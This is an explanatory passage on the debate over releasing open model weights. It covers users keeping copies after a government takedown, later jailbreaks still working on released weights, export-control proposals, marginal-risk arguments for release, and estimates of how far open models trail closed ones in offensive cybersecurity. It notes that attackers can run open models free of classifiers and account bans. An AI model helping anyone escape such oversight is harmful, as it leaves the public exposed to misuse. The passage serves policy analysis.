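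Holding the weights also protects users from other people's changes. An auditor who tests a downloaded copy knows that the same copy will be running next month, whereas staff can alter a hosted system overnight. When the American government's order took Claude Fable 5 offline, its users lost access for 19 days. No order could have cut off a model already on their own machines. This is an advantage for an ordinary business, which gives up little safety if it installs updates.

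The case against release rests on the same fact, because an order can't take a model away from a criminal group any more than it can from a hospital. Every jailbreak, training method or better harness invented later will also work on the old weights, so the risk of a release can grow for years after the developer can no longer respond. Governments can restrict only future releases. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities, but even if adopted, these rules wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

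Much of the disagreement is about what a new release adds. OpenAI argued for releasing gpt-oss on the grounds that similar models were already available. If so, withholding it would protect almost nobody. This argument is strong when a new model only matches existing open models, but weaker when the developer compares it with closed ones, as Moonshot partly did, because closed models come with classifiers, account bans and a developer who can still patch them. An open model that is less capable than closed models can still be the most capable one an attacker can use without supervision.

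If nobody can fix the model, defenders have to protect whatever it could be used to attack. They can repair flaws in their software, or tighten the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders, before open models match the abilities of closed ones. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as the time defenders have to prepare. It estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind in offensive cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That is a short time to repair the world's software, judging by how slowly websites dealt with SQL injection.
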